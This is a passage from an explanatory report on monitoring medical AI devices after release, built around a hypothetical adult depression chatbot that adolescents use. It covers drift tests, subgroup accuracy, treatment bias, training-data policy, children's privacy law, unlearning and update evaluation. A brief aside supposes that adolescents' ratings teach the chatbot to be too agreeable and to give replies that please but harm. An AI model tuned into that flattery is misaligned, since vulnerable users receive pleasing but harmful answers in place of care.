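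|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | More users whose recorded age or diagnosis is outside the labelled population | Adolescents on adults' accounts | At sign-up |
| Inputs | Messages or images unlike the earlier ones | Familiar inputs with a new meaning | After enough new records, often days to months |
| Outputs | A change in scores or alerts | Wrong scores that look normal | At about the same time as inputs |
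| Accuracy | More errors | Errors in a small group, or in patients whose treatment changed | After diagnoses or outcomes, often weeks to months |

### Who is using the device

Counting patients by age is the quickest check if the maker has reliable age data. Suppose a hospital runs 500 X-rays a week through a device for adults, and 1% of them, or five a week, normally come from patients under 22. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 12. If the share rises to 4%, the hospital can expect about 20 and should notice within a week.

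The same count could miss every adolescent using the chatbot, because a provider prescribed each account to an adult and the recorded ages may not change. The maker could look for indirect signs, such as heavier use after school or an account that alternates between two writing styles, but these can also appear when only the adult uses the account. It could estimate age from the wording of messages, as it might to keep adolescents' messages out of training, but it would first need to test those estimates on users whose ages it knew.

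The records may also omit other important characteristics. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, trained a model to find diabetic eye disease in images of the retina. Its sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups. A hospital that did not record ethnicity could not use patient counts to detect a shift towards a group in which the model misses more cases.

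### Whether the inputs look unfamiliar

A maker can compare the inputs themselves without any information about the users. One way is a two-sample test, which checks whether a batch of new inputs differs from a batch of old ones by more than chance would explain. A widely used version is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A model first turns each message or image into a list of numbers, and a formula then scores how similar any two lists are, from near 0 for very different inputs to 1 for identical ones. The test statistic is:

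MMD² = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If both batches come from the same kinds of users, an old message should be about as similar to a new one as to another old one, so the statistic will be close to zero. For example, if the average similarity is 0.60 within the old batch, 0.58 within the new one and 0.57 between them, the statistic is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.57 = 0.04.

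To find out whether 0.04 is unusually large, the maker mixes the two batches together, splits them at random and recalculates the statistic many times. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, use 999 random splits and calculate

p = (1 + b) ÷ (1 + 999)

where b is the number of splits that give a value at least as large as the real one. If 12 splits do, p is 0.013, and a maker that alarms below 0.05 would raise an alarm. A maker that ran this test every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any real change, so it would need a stricter limit for repeated testing.

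In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) applied MMD to 239,235 adult chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. They compared batches of 500 images, usually drawn from 30-day periods, and combined the images with the outputs of a model trained to detect 14 findings. The test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave after a delay, although the model's average AUC hardly changed.

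The AUC measured only how well the model still recognised the 14 findings, which did not include COVID-19, so a stable AUC does not mean that the model coped well with the new disease. An input test could therefore warn a maker about patients its usual accuracy figures do not cover.

COVID-19 changed many X-rays at once, whereas a new group of users may change only a few. Kore and colleagues simulated smaller changes with batches of 4,000 images. Replacing 5% of the new batch with X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm. This raised the group's share from about 6% to 11%. For patients aged 65 and over, they had to replace 30% of the batch. The researchers could not explain the difference. Rarity alone did not account for it, because the test detected extra inpatients more easily than extra outpatients, even though inpatients were more common.

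Batch size also affected detection. When the researchers added extra male patients, batches of 4,000 triggered an alarm once the added share reached 40%, but batches of 500 never did. A chatbot with 2,000 users a month would need two months to collect one record from each of 4,000 users.

Other tests detect some changes better. Koch and colleagues trained a second model to tell old retinal images from new ones. If the model does this better than chance on images it has not seen, the two sets must differ. With 500 images for training and 500 for testing, this method reliably detected a shift towards patients with other illnesses or towards poorer-quality images. It needed 30,000 training images to detect a change in the ratio of men to women 79% of the time, probably because sex is not visible in a retinal image.

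Their work also explains why checking for unusual individuals is not enough. If a hospital's patients shift from a mixture of groups to mostly one of them, each new image still resembles some of the old ones, and only the batch as a whole looks different. Adolescents' messages may also be hard to spot individually, since plenty of adults write about exams or arguments at home.

In the most relevant simulation for out-of-label users, a team led by FDA scientists added children's X-rays to a stream of 100 adult X-rays a day (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*). The team measured how far each day's images were from typical adult ones and kept a running total of the differences. When children made up 3–5% of the images, the total triggered an alarm within a day.

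That speed is encouraging, but the method also raised false alarms before the change. Zamzmi and colleagues suggest some of the older children's X-rays were very similar to adults', which would make adolescents the hardest group to detect. The children's images also came from a different dataset, so the method may have partly detected a change of hospital. It flagged 85.4% of the children's X-rays and 85.2% of X-rays from a Spanish hospital.

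A maker also could not use these flags to pick out the children, because the method wrongly flagged 14.9% of adult X-rays. On a day with four children and 96 adults, it would flag about three children and 14 adults.

### Whether the outputs change

An unfamiliar input may not change a device's output. Badea and colleagues altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast, and tested two models. A monitor of the models' internal descriptions of the images raised an alarm in 97% of cases, while a monitor of their outputs did so in 52%. In six further tests, the researchers changed the internal descriptions without changing any output. The first monitor raised an alarm in all six tests, and the output monitor raised none.

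So an alarm about inputs is a reason to investigate, but not evidence of harm. The average change in the models' predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much less accurate those probabilities had become, while a test on the models' internal descriptions was the best guide to a loss of AUC, so a maker has reason to watch both. However, both models had failed the researchers' own minimum standard for accuracy, and the changes were artificial rather than caused by new patients.

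Outputs can also reveal a difference in age. Subasri and colleagues compared groups of patients using the outputs of their Toronto mortality model. Among adults under 65, the shift was larger the younger the patients were, while men and women did not differ significantly. But the researchers compared whole age groups, and a few young patients among many older ones would be harder to detect.

In an invented example, the chatbot refers 10% of adults and 20% of adolescents to a clinician. If adolescents become 4% of its 2,000 monthly users, monthly referrals will rise from 200 to 208. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 13, so the maker would have no reason to notice the increase.

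Outputs can also look normal when they are wrong. In the earlier irritability example, irritable adolescents got the same estimate as irritable adults, which was far too low for the adolescents. More irritable adolescents could therefore start using the system without producing any unusual scores.

Some newer methods try to estimate errors before any diagnoses arrive. Badea and colleagues describe one that trains a second model to predict which of the first model's outputs are probably wrong, and raises an alarm when their share grows. They tried a version of this method, but their second model was too weak for the results to be a fair test. The method has a more basic problem for the chatbot, because a second model trained only on adults' errors may not detect the chatbot's errors with adolescents.

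### Whether accuracy falls

A rise in errors is more direct evidence of harm, but it appears last because someone must first establish who was ill. Suppose the chatbot normally misses 10% of depressed users. For every 100 users whom clinicians later diagnose with depression, the maker expects 10 misses, with a standard deviation of 3. The maker could raise an alarm whenever a batch of 100 contains more than 19 misses, three standard deviations above the expected number. This would catch a sudden failure but would usually not detect a rise from 10 to 14 misses.

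A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, the kind of running total that Zamzmi and colleagues kept for X-rays, is better at finding small, lasting increases. After each batch, the maker updates the total S:

S = max(0, previous S + misses − 10 − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up in S, which never falls below zero. The maker raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Common choices are half a standard deviation for k and four standard deviations for h, which are 1.5 and 12 here. If every batch now contains 14 misses, S rises by 2.5 each time and triggers an alarm at the fifth batch, when it reaches 12.5. A smaller k or h would give earlier alarms but also more false ones.

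### How a small group disappears in the average

Now suppose the chatbot's sensitivity is 90% in adults and 60% in adolescents, who make up 4% of the cases. Overall sensitivity is:

0.96 × 90% + 0.04 × 60% = 88.8%

The chatbot misses depressed adolescents four times as often as depressed adults, but its overall detection rate is only 1.2 percentage points below its rate for adults.

The CUSUM chart would not help much. A batch of 100 cases now contains 11.2 misses on average, and S rises only when a batch contains more than 11.5, so an alarm would depend on an unlucky run of batches. With 2,000 users a month, of whom 10% are depressed, an alarm would take roughly a year and a half on average.

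Separate figures for adolescents solve this problem, but they rest on very few cases. Of the 2,000 monthly users, 80 are adolescents, and eight of those are depressed. If the chatbot finds six of the eight, its sensitivity appears to be 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%. The result is consistent with a true sensitivity of either 60% or 90%. A maker that reported "no significant difference from adults" would be correct, but readers could take this as evidence that the chatbot works equally well for both groups. The maker should also report the number of cases and the confidence interval.

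Pooling the results over several months narrows the interval. If the chatbot had found 14 of about 24 depressed adolescents after three months (58%), the interval would be about 37% to 78%, which rules out the adult figure of 90%. The maker could also keep a separate CUSUM chart for adolescents. At the adult miss rate, the maker would expect 0.8 misses a month among eight cases, but it would see about 3.2. With k and h set as before, the alarm would come after about two months, though false alarms would be more common with such small numbers.

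Pooling several months of data makes sense only while the device and its users stay roughly the same. If the maker releases an update in the second month, the three-month figure mixes data from two versions. A long period can also hide a short surge, as happened with COVID-19 in the Toronto data. To detect both surges and small groups, a maker needs to look at recent weeks for all users and longer periods for each subgroup.

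The way a maker chooses cases for review can also hide a new group. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that mix used to match its patients. If the device is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women, the hospital measures an error rate of 11%. If women become 90% of the patients and the hospital keeps the same sample, it will still measure 11%, though the true rate is 19%. An input test could prompt the hospital to change the sample. For the chatbot, a random sample of 100 users would include about four adolescents, probably none of them depressed, so the maker would need to add more adolescents to the sample.

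### Why treatment distorts the results

Even with complete records, a maker can misjudge a device whose alerts lead to treatment. In the earlier prevention example, successful treatment made correct alerts look wrong. Feng and colleagues note that the more effective a device is, the faster its performance will appear to decline.

Looking only at untreated patients avoids the effect of treatment on outcomes, but these patients are mostly people the device considered low-risk. In an invented example, a device correctly estimates a 10% risk for 900 patients and a 40% risk for another 100. Doctors treat 10% of the first group and 80% of the second. That leaves 830 untreated patients, of whom 89 (10.7%) have the event. If doctors come to trust the device more and treat 95% of the second group, the rate among untreated patients falls to 10.2%, although neither the device nor the patients have changed.

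*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing untreated patients only with others who have the same predicted risk. In the example, 40% of the untreated patients in the high-risk group have the event, whether doctors treat 80% or 95% of that group. If the true risk in the group rises to 60%, the maker can expect 12 events among the group's 20 untreated patients instead of 8.

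This works if doctors' decisions depend only on the predicted risk, or on other factors that the maker has recorded and can match. It fails if doctors treat the patients who look sickest for reasons that are not in the records, because the untreated patients will be healthier than their predicted risk implies. Feng and colleagues show that the maker can still detect a change if this bias stays constant over time. An influx of adolescents could change the bias, for instance if doctors were quicker to treat a 16-year-old than an adult with the same predicted risk.

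The researchers built a CUSUM chart on this comparison. It adds up the gaps between predictions and outcomes from every possible starting date and uses the largest total. To set the alarm limit, the maker simulates many sequences of outcomes in which the predictions are still right, then chooses a limit that only, say, 10% of those sequences would cross at any time during the monitoring period.

In simulations where the decline was worst among high-risk patients, the alarm came later when doctors trusted the device more, because they left fewer of those patients untreated. In the example above, treating 95% of the high-risk group would leave only five people to learn from. An alternative method, which gives more weight to patients who were unlikely to go untreated, never raised an alarm when trust was high.

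The team also tried its chart on a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients in San Francisco. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, and the chart raised an alarm in late 2020. By then the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' health. The chart could not show which of these caused the alarm.

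A maker also has to decide what kind of decline should count. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulated three options: tracking the average accuracy of the device's positive and negative predictions, tracking it within chosen subgroups, and checking whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any of those subgroups. The third gave the fastest alarms among the methods that corrected for treatment. A chart that ignored treatment was sometimes the fastest and sometimes among the slowest, so its speed would be unpredictable. The affected subgroups in these simulations made up 35–40% of patients, and a 4% group would be much harder to detect.

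### What is harder for a therapy chatbot

The FDA has asked for public comment on how to monitor AI devices after release, but most published tests of monitoring methods use medical images or hospital records. A hospital usually records a patient's age and finds out within weeks whether the patient died. The depression chatbot's maker may not learn the user's age or whether the user was depressed.

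To measure accuracy, the maker would need a clinician to assess users independently, but people use the chatbot alone at home. Symptom questionnaires are quicker, but users fill them in themselves, and the chatbot's replies may have influenced their answers. If the chatbot tells a user that she is probably depressed, she might describe her symptoms differently afterwards.

Many users will also stop using the chatbot before anyone can measure whether it helped them. Suppose 80 of 100 adults and 40 of 100 adolescents complete a questionnaire after a month, and 60% of those who respond in each group have improved. The chatbot seems to help both groups equally. But the true rates would be 48% for adults and 24% for adolescents if nobody who left had improved, and 68% and 84% if everyone who left had. The results are therefore very weak evidence about adolescents, and they could even look better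 over time if the users the chatbot helped least left first. Feng and colleagues list a device's effect on who stays as a source of bias in monitoring, but do not simulate it. The drop-out rate is available early, so a sudden rise would be a good reason to contact the people who left.

Unknown ages make every subgroup figure less reliable. If four of the eight depressed adolescents each month use their parents' accounts, the maker will need twice as long to collect the same number of adolescent cases. Those four will be counted as adults and will lower the adult sensitivity from 90% to 89.4%, a change too small to notice. If all eight use their parents' accounts, the maker will have no adolescent figure to report.

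The maker could instead contact a random sample of account holders and ask who uses the chatbot. If adolescents used 4% of accounts, a sample of 75 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those accounts. This assumes that people answer honestly and that parents know when their children use the chatbot, but most of the young users whom McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed had told nobody about their use.

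## Which new data should a model be allowed to learn from?

A maker that discovers adolescents among the chatbot's users must decide what to do with their conversations. A data-restriction policy is the maker's rule for which data collected during use may go into training, evaluation or neither. The table compares five policies, assuming for now that the maker knows which user each piece of data came from.

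| Policy for adolescents' data | Who benefits | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use everything | Adolescents, if the next version suits them better | Adults, if the model cannot tell the groups apart |
| Exclude it | Adults | Adolescents who keep using a device that does not improve for them |
| Hold it for evaluation only | Adults, and adolescents if the maker acts on the results | The maker, which has to store and assess sensitive data |
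| Admit it after human review | Both groups, because fewer false records enter training | The maker, which pays the reviewers, and adults if pooling still shifts their results |
| Train a separate version | Both groups, if each user gets the right version | The maker, and anyone who gets the wrong version |

In the earlier irritability example, excluding adolescents' data would prevent the needless referrals of irritable adults. But the chatbot would keep missing depressed adolescents as long as they used it. If the maker also deleted their records, it would lose its best evidence of the problem.

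Using adolescents' data only for evaluation protects adults equally well, because the model doesn't train on it. The maker can also measure how often the chatbot misses depression in 16-year-olds, and then warn prescribers or have the chatbot direct such users to other help. But the maker must not tune the chatbot on the same records, or its measured performance will look better than its performance in new users.

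Human review helps when some records are false, for example because a clinician accepted a wrong alert, but it does not prevent pooling. All 250 adolescent records in the irritability example were correct, so a reviewer who checked only accuracy would have admitted every one, and the new version would still have referred all irritable adults.

A separate version for adolescents would keep their data out of the adult model, and the FDA's advisers favoured a separate device for each age group. The main difficulty is that the adolescent version would have few cases to learn from. If 100 of the chatbot's 2,000 monthly users are adolescents and 10% of them are depressed, a year of use would provide at most about 120 depressed adolescents, even if a clinician diagnosed every one.

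A maker may not need to exclude adolescents' data. To do so, it must know which users are adolescents, and it could then give the model each user's age instead. With a flexible model and enough good records, that would solve the pooling problem and let adolescents benefit too. Excluding their ratings is easier to defend, because a model that receives both ages and ratings might learn which harmful replies adolescents like. A maker could reasonably train on adolescents' confirmed diagnoses but not their ratings.

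### How a maker can check age

The prescription record should give the patient's age correctly, but it doesn't show who is using a shared account. The maker could ask users their age instead, but they may lie, especially if the true answer would lock them out. Kurbo, a weight-loss app that WW (formerly Weight Watchers) offered to children as young as eight, let users sign up alone if they said they were at least 13. According to a complaint on behalf of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), hundreds of users who did so between 2014 and 2019 later changed their birthdates to ones that made them under 13, and kept their access until FTC staff contacted the companies behind the app. In its guidance on the case, the FTC advises businesses to watch for this kind of contradiction.

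Estimating age from behaviour, such as wording or time of day, can work on a shared account, but it misses some adolescents and wrongly flags some adults. In a hypothetical group of 100 adolescents and 1,900 adults, a check that catches 80% of the adolescents and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would miss 20 adolescents and flag 95 adults.

| | Adolescents | Adults | Adolescent share |
|---|---|---|---|
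| All users | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Flagged and excluded | 80 | 95 | 46% |
| Left in the training data | 20 | 1,805 | 1.1% |

Even this imperfect check could prevent the pooling effect. With one record per user and the earlier rates of irritability (30% of adolescents' records and 10% of adults'), the check lowers the model's estimate for irritable users from 25.5%, which is above the 25% referral threshold, to 21.3%. The check would be less effective for ratings. If each adolescent again supplies six times as many ratings as an adult, the 20 adolescents the check missed still account for 6.2% of all ratings.

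More than half of the people excluded are adults, and these adults are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose 190 of the 1,900 adults are under 26, and they receive 60 of the 95 false flags because they write more like adolescents. The maker then loses 32% of the data from these young adults but only 2% of the data from older ones, although both groups are in the labelled population. A stricter check might catch 95% of adolescents, cutting their share of the remaining data to 0.3%, but wrongly exclude 20% of adults.

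Mistakes in the check also affect the other policies. Suppose, as before, that sensitivity is 90% in adults and 60% in adolescents, and that depression is equally common in both groups. A maker that reserved the flagged users' data for evaluation and treated all of those users as adolescents would measure a sensitivity of about 76%. To find the true figure for adolescents, it would need to confirm the ages of at least a sample of the flagged users.

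The mistakes matter most if the maker uses the check to decide which version someone receives. In the example, 95 adults would get a chatbot built for adolescents, and 20 adolescents would get the adult one. Wrongly excluding a record loses some data, but sending a patient to the wrong version changes that patient's care, so the check would need to be more accurate to assign versions than to filter data.

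### Filtering out unfamiliar data

A maker that does not know users' ages could let its model learn only from new data that resemble the original training data. In *Robust by Design*, Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026) built such a filter for a model that examines images of glomeruli, the kidney's tiny filtering units, from patients with lupus. The model looks for "proliferative" damage, such as an excess of cells, which affects the choice of treatment. The dataset contained 9,674 images from Germany and the United States, and 1,907 of them showed this damage.

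The method has three stages:

1. The model turns each new image into a list of numbers and compares it with the average of the training images. It uses two measures of distance and one of similarity. On each measure, the new image must be at least as close to the average as the nearest 80% of the training images.
2. Five copies of the model each assess the image 50 times, with random parts of the network switched off. The team averages the 250 probabilities and calculates how uncertain the result is. The image passes if its uncertainty is below about 0.247.
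3. The team adds the image to the training data, retrains the model and tests it again. It accepts the update if AUC, accuracy, sensitivity and specificity have each fallen by no more than 5% and the uncertainty limit has risen by no more than 5%.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If p is the average probability of proliferative damage, then

H = −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This value is zero when the model is certain and highest when p is 50%. If the team used natural logarithms, as in this formula, a limit of 0.247 admits images to which the model gives a probability above about 93% or below about 7%.

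Daouk and colleagues tested the method with five images, adding one at a time. All five updates passed, with AUC staying at about 0.92 and accuracy at about 89%. But sensitivity fell every time, from about 62.6% to between 59.9% and 61.1%, so the model missed four to seven more of the roughly 257 test images with proliferative damage.

The new images may not have caused this fall. Each copy of the model trained on about 6,600 images, so one more should make little difference. All five updates were also compared with the same original training run, so if that run happened to have unusually high sensitivity, every update would look worse. The team could have checked this by retraining several times without adding new images.

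The experiment is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the method prevents a decline in performance. A single image could hardly have lowered performance much even without a filter, and the team did not test unfiltered images for comparison.

The 5% tolerance is also loose for sensitivity. Because it is relative, it allows sensitivity to fall by about 3.1 percentage points in a single update, or eight more missed images. Such losses could add up over repeated updates. Accuracy would be a poor way to detect them, because about 80% of the images show no proliferative damage, so a small rise in specificity can offset the missed cases.

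### What the filter lets through

The model trained on the images with its own predictions as labels, although an expert had labelled every image in the dataset. If the model is confident and wrong, it learns its own mistake. The uncertainty limit reduces this risk but does not remove it. In the test set, the model was more uncertain about a wrongly classified image than about a correctly classified one roughly 84% of the time.

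A depression chatbot could make the same kind of mistake with an adolescent who only hints at suicide. If it puts her risk at 2%, that estimate would be confident enough to meet the uncertainty limit, and her conversation would enter the training data as an example of someone not at risk.

The filter also tends to exclude unusual patients, as Daouk and colleagues acknowledge. Each of its three distance or similarity limits rejects the most distant 20% of the original training images, so at least 20% would fail if they arrived as new images. The share could be as high as 60% if each limit rejected different images. The team had set aside about 145 new images but does not report how many failed.

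Suppose that 5% of new patients have a rare form of a disease, and that the filter admits 10% of their images and 70% of everyone else's. Their images would then make up only 0.7% of the new training data, and the model would have little chance to improve for the patients it probably handles worst.

Such a filter is therefore a poor substitute for an age check. It would reject some adults who express themselves unusually and admit adolescents who write like adults, even when the same words mean something different coming from a 16-year-old. Daouk and colleagues suggest using human review to learn from unusual cases, which seems a better use of reviewers' time than checking records that look like thousands of others.

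Comparison with the training data can also help the unusual patient directly. *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes comparing each patient's image with the device's training and testing data before the device is used. If the image were an outlier, the physician could avoid the device, seek another check or treat its output with less confidence. This would be harder with the chatbot, because the patient uses it alone at home.

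### Children's privacy law

US law restricts the use of some children's data, even when the data would be useful for training. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) applies to online services that are directed to children under 13 or that have actual knowledge of collecting their personal information. These services generally need a parent's verifiable consent before they collect or use that information.

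The 2025 amendments, most of which companies had to follow by 22 April 2026, require a company to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's personal information to a third party for training or developing AI. If the chatbot's maker knew that a user was 12, it would need this consent before sending her conversations to the supplier of its language model for training.

A company that wants to use the data to improve its own service must say so in its online notice. It must also state why it needs to keep the data and when it will delete them. It cannot keep them indefinitely, so it could not store a 12-year-old's conversations for years in case they proved useful for evaluation.

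The rule still lets mixed-audience services rely on the age a visitor gives, if they ask neutrally and do not encourage a false answer. Some commenters wanted further verification, but the FTC declined to require it. The maker of a device for adults may even have a reason not to check users' ages, since its duties can depend on knowing that a child is using the service.

The FTC has since tried to make age checks easier. Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026) explains that the agency will not take action against certain services that collect personal information without prior parental consent, provided they collect and use it only to verify age. According to the law firm Pillsbury, these services must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the results are likely to be reasonably accurate. The policy probably would not cover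 an age estimate based on therapy messages, because the maker also collects those messages for treatment.

None of these rules protect the 16-year-old. A proposed law, COPPA 2.0, would extend federal protection to ages 13 to 16 and let teenagers or their parents request deletion of personal information. The Senate passed it in March 2026, but it was still not law as the new school year approached, according to KESQ's *Children's online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026). The House passed its own version on 29 June as part of a larger package, according to Bernard's *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (2026). The Senate's version would not cover users aged 17 to 21, who are also too young for the hypothetical chatbot.

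### The order to delete Kurbo's models

A company that uses children's data unlawfully can lose both the data and the model trained on them. In the 2022 settlement of the Kurbo case, WW and Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data they had illegally collected from children under 13, and destroy any algorithms derived from them. The companies had 30 days to delete the data unless they obtained parents' consent to use them. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* describes the destruction of algorithms as a new remedy in children's privacy cases.

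The order covers models developed "in whole or in part" with the children's information. Read literally, that could include a model trained almost entirely on adults' data. According to an analysis on JD Supra, there was no indication of which algorithms, if any, the requirement would affect, so the case does not show how such a deletion works in practice.

Destroying a medical device's model could also harm adults who depend on it. The maker would be much better off if it had kept an earlier version that was never trained on the children's data. It would need to know which records each version was trained on, including versions built by further training an older one.

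### Why removing data from a trained model is hard

With some simple models, the maker can remove a record's effect exactly. In the irritability example, the pooled estimate of 30% came from 300 depressed people among 1,000 users. Subtracting the 250 adolescents, 150 of whom were depressed, leaves 150 depressed people among 750 users, which is the original 20%.

Training adjusts a language model's parameters repeatedly, and each adjustment depends on the earlier ones. The model does not keep separate counts that the maker could subtract. In the earlier invented model, where each training step closes one-tenth of the gap, one step on adolescents' records raises the estimate from 20% to 24%. A step towards the adults' 20% then lowers it to 23.6%. Subtracting the 4 points that the adolescent step added gives 19.6%, not the 20% that training only on adults would give, because the adolescent data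 also changed the size of the adult step.

Exact removal therefore usually means retraining without the data, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, need less. But *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) says that the accuracy of most of these methods, and how far anyone can certify that the data are gone, remain poorly understood. Most of the theory concerns models much simpler than a chatbot.

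Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether a company has removed the data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, warns that a company could present only the favourable results. Some verification methods also have weaknesses that would let a company keep the data's influence on its model and still pass.

Even completely removing one person's data from a model can put at risk the privacy of people whose data remain. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that, for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct almost all the training data if the system handles each deletion as if it had been perfectly retrained without the deleted data. This does not mean that every medical model is vulnerable.

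Removing data also does not guarantee that the chatbot will behave differently. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that generative models can produce information that their training data did not explicitly contain. If adolescents' ratings taught the chatbot to be too agreeable, it might stay that way after the maker removed those ratings, because some adults' ratings reward the same behaviour. If the adolescents' ratings also shaped the reward model, the maker would have to retrain that model before retraining the chatbot.

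A maker can avoid much of this work by keeping new conversations out of training for a fixed period, such as 60 days. In that time it could run its age check and ask a sample of account holders to say who had been using the chatbot. If it found a conversation it should not use, deleting the record would be enough, because no model would have learned from it yet.

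## How should an update be tested, and when should it be withdrawn?

Suppose the depression chatbot's maker has built a new version. The maker has also assembled a new test set, because the old one no longer represents the chatbot's users. If the new version scores higher on the new set than the old version did on the old set, the model may have improved, or the new test cases may be easier.

Burgon and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models whose scores both rise from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update. In the first case, the old model would also have scored 0.8 on the new data, so the update achieved nothing. In the second, the old model would still have scored 0.6, so the whole gain came from the update. Using the same test set for every update would make versions easier to compare, but the maker could gradually fit the model to those patients.

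### Separating the model from the test data

Burgon and colleagues propose three measures. M_V is the model after update V, D_V is the test set for that update, and S(M|D) is the score of model M on dataset D.

learning = S(M_V|D_V) − S(M_V−1|D_V)

potential = S(M_V−1|D_V−1) − S(M_V−1|D_V)

retention = weighted average of the new model's scores on all earlier test sets

Learning is the difference in performance between the new and old models on the same new data. Potential is how much worse the old model does on the new data than on its own test set, which indicates how much an update could improve performance. Retention is how well the new model still handles earlier patients.

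In a hypothetical first update, the old test set contains only adults, and the new one contains adults and adolescents. Each score is the share of users the chatbot assesses correctly.

| | Adults only | Adults and adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| New version | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Learning is 0.83 − 0.78 = 0.05, potential is 0.85 − 0.78 = 0.07, and retention is 0.80. A maker that scored each version only on its own test set would see accuracy fall from 0.85 to 0.83. This change of −0.02, which always equals learning minus potential, does not show that accuracy among adults fell by 0.05, from 0.85 to 0.80. If adolescents make up a quarter of the new test set, and its adults are like those in the old one, accuracy for adolescents rose from 0.57 to 0.92. The maker should still not give this version to adults, the only patients the device is labeled for.

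The maker needs to compare retention with the old version's performance, because a value of 0.80 may look acceptable even if the old version scored 0.85 on the same adults. Retention also gives more weight to recent test sets. Burgon and colleagues multiply the weight by e^−0.5, or about 0.61, for each step back in time, so the original test set counts for only about 10% of retention by the fourth update. A fall of 0.10 among the original adults would then lower retention by just 0.01. Burgon and colleagues allow for other weights and note that retention matters most when the earlier populations are still among the device's intended patients. Adults will always be among this chatbot's intended patients, so the maker should report the score for adults separately at every update.

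### Three experiments with chest X-rays

Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on a model that classifies chest X-rays, updating it four times in each experiment. They defined populations by image collection and type of X-ray equipment, with two of each. Each version had 1,050 patients for training and 300 for testing, half of them with the disease. They measured AUC and repeated each experiment 25 times.

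| Experiment | AUC on the current test set | Learning and potential | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual move from one population to another | Fairly stable | Learning closely followed potential | Fairly stable |
| The same move, with only the model's last layer free to change | Fell gradually | Learning never reached potential | Fairly stable |
| Faster move through three populations | Rose unevenly | Both jumped when a new population appeared | Rose when the third population appeared |

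In the third experiment, AUC was highest and potential was lowest after the second update, which suggests the test set had become easier. After the third update, AUC fell slightly but retention rose. A maker that looked only at AUC on the current test set might have wrongly concluded the third update had damaged the model.

These experiments are weak evidence of how training on adolescents' data would affect a model's accuracy on adults. A different X-ray machine changes how an image looks, whereas a 16-year-old's irritability may also mean something different from an adult's. The experiments kept the share of diseased patients at half, so they did not test the effect of changing prevalence. Each dataset also included some of the previous one's data, which probably helped the model stay accurate on earlier patients. A model updated on adolescents' records alone could lose much more of its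 accuracy on adults.

### When accuracy stays the same but patients' results change

An update can change many people's results without changing overall accuracy. Suppose the old and new versions each assess 800 of 1,000 adults correctly, but the new one corrects 50 of the old one's mistakes and makes 50 new ones. Accuracy stays at 80%, yet 100 people get a different result. A maker can count these changes, or flips, by running both versions on the same adults.

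Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, measured flips in a model for young people with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted which weeks would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar, each lasting at least three hours. They used about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 in four US datasets. They divided each dataset into six batches by date, with each patient in only one batch, and compared four ways of updating the model.

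The table gives results from the analysis comparing older and younger children. The detection gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of high-risk weeks the model detected. Arbitrariness reflects how often models trained on resampled versions of the same data disagree about a case.

| Update strategy | AUC | Detection gap | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
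| Train on the latest batch only | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Train on a random sample of all past batches | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Train on all past data | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The random sample did better than the latest batch alone, even though it was only about the size of one batch, so the improvement seems to have come from the wider range of patients rather than from more data. Using all the data mainly made the predictions less arbitrary.

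Bilionis and colleagues conclude that training on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their averages support this for age and caregivers' education when compared with the two strategies that used older data. But the detection gap between boys and girls was 0.13 with the latest batch, the smallest of the four strategies, and 0.21 without updates. A maker would need to check each group rather than assume that one strategy is fairest for all.

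Between consecutive updates, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped. The researchers called a person's predictions unstable if more than 20% of them flipped. By this definition, 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones had unstable predictions. Instability was also more common among girls and among children from poorer households. These differences did not always appear in the overall accuracy figures.

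Everyone in the study was under 20, so the study cannot show how adding adolescents' data affects adults aged 22 and over. Its models were also fairly weak, with an average AUC of at most 0.65. Still, a depression chatbot's maker could use the same method and report how many adults' results changed, in which direction, and how many of the changes were mistakes.

### How small losses add up

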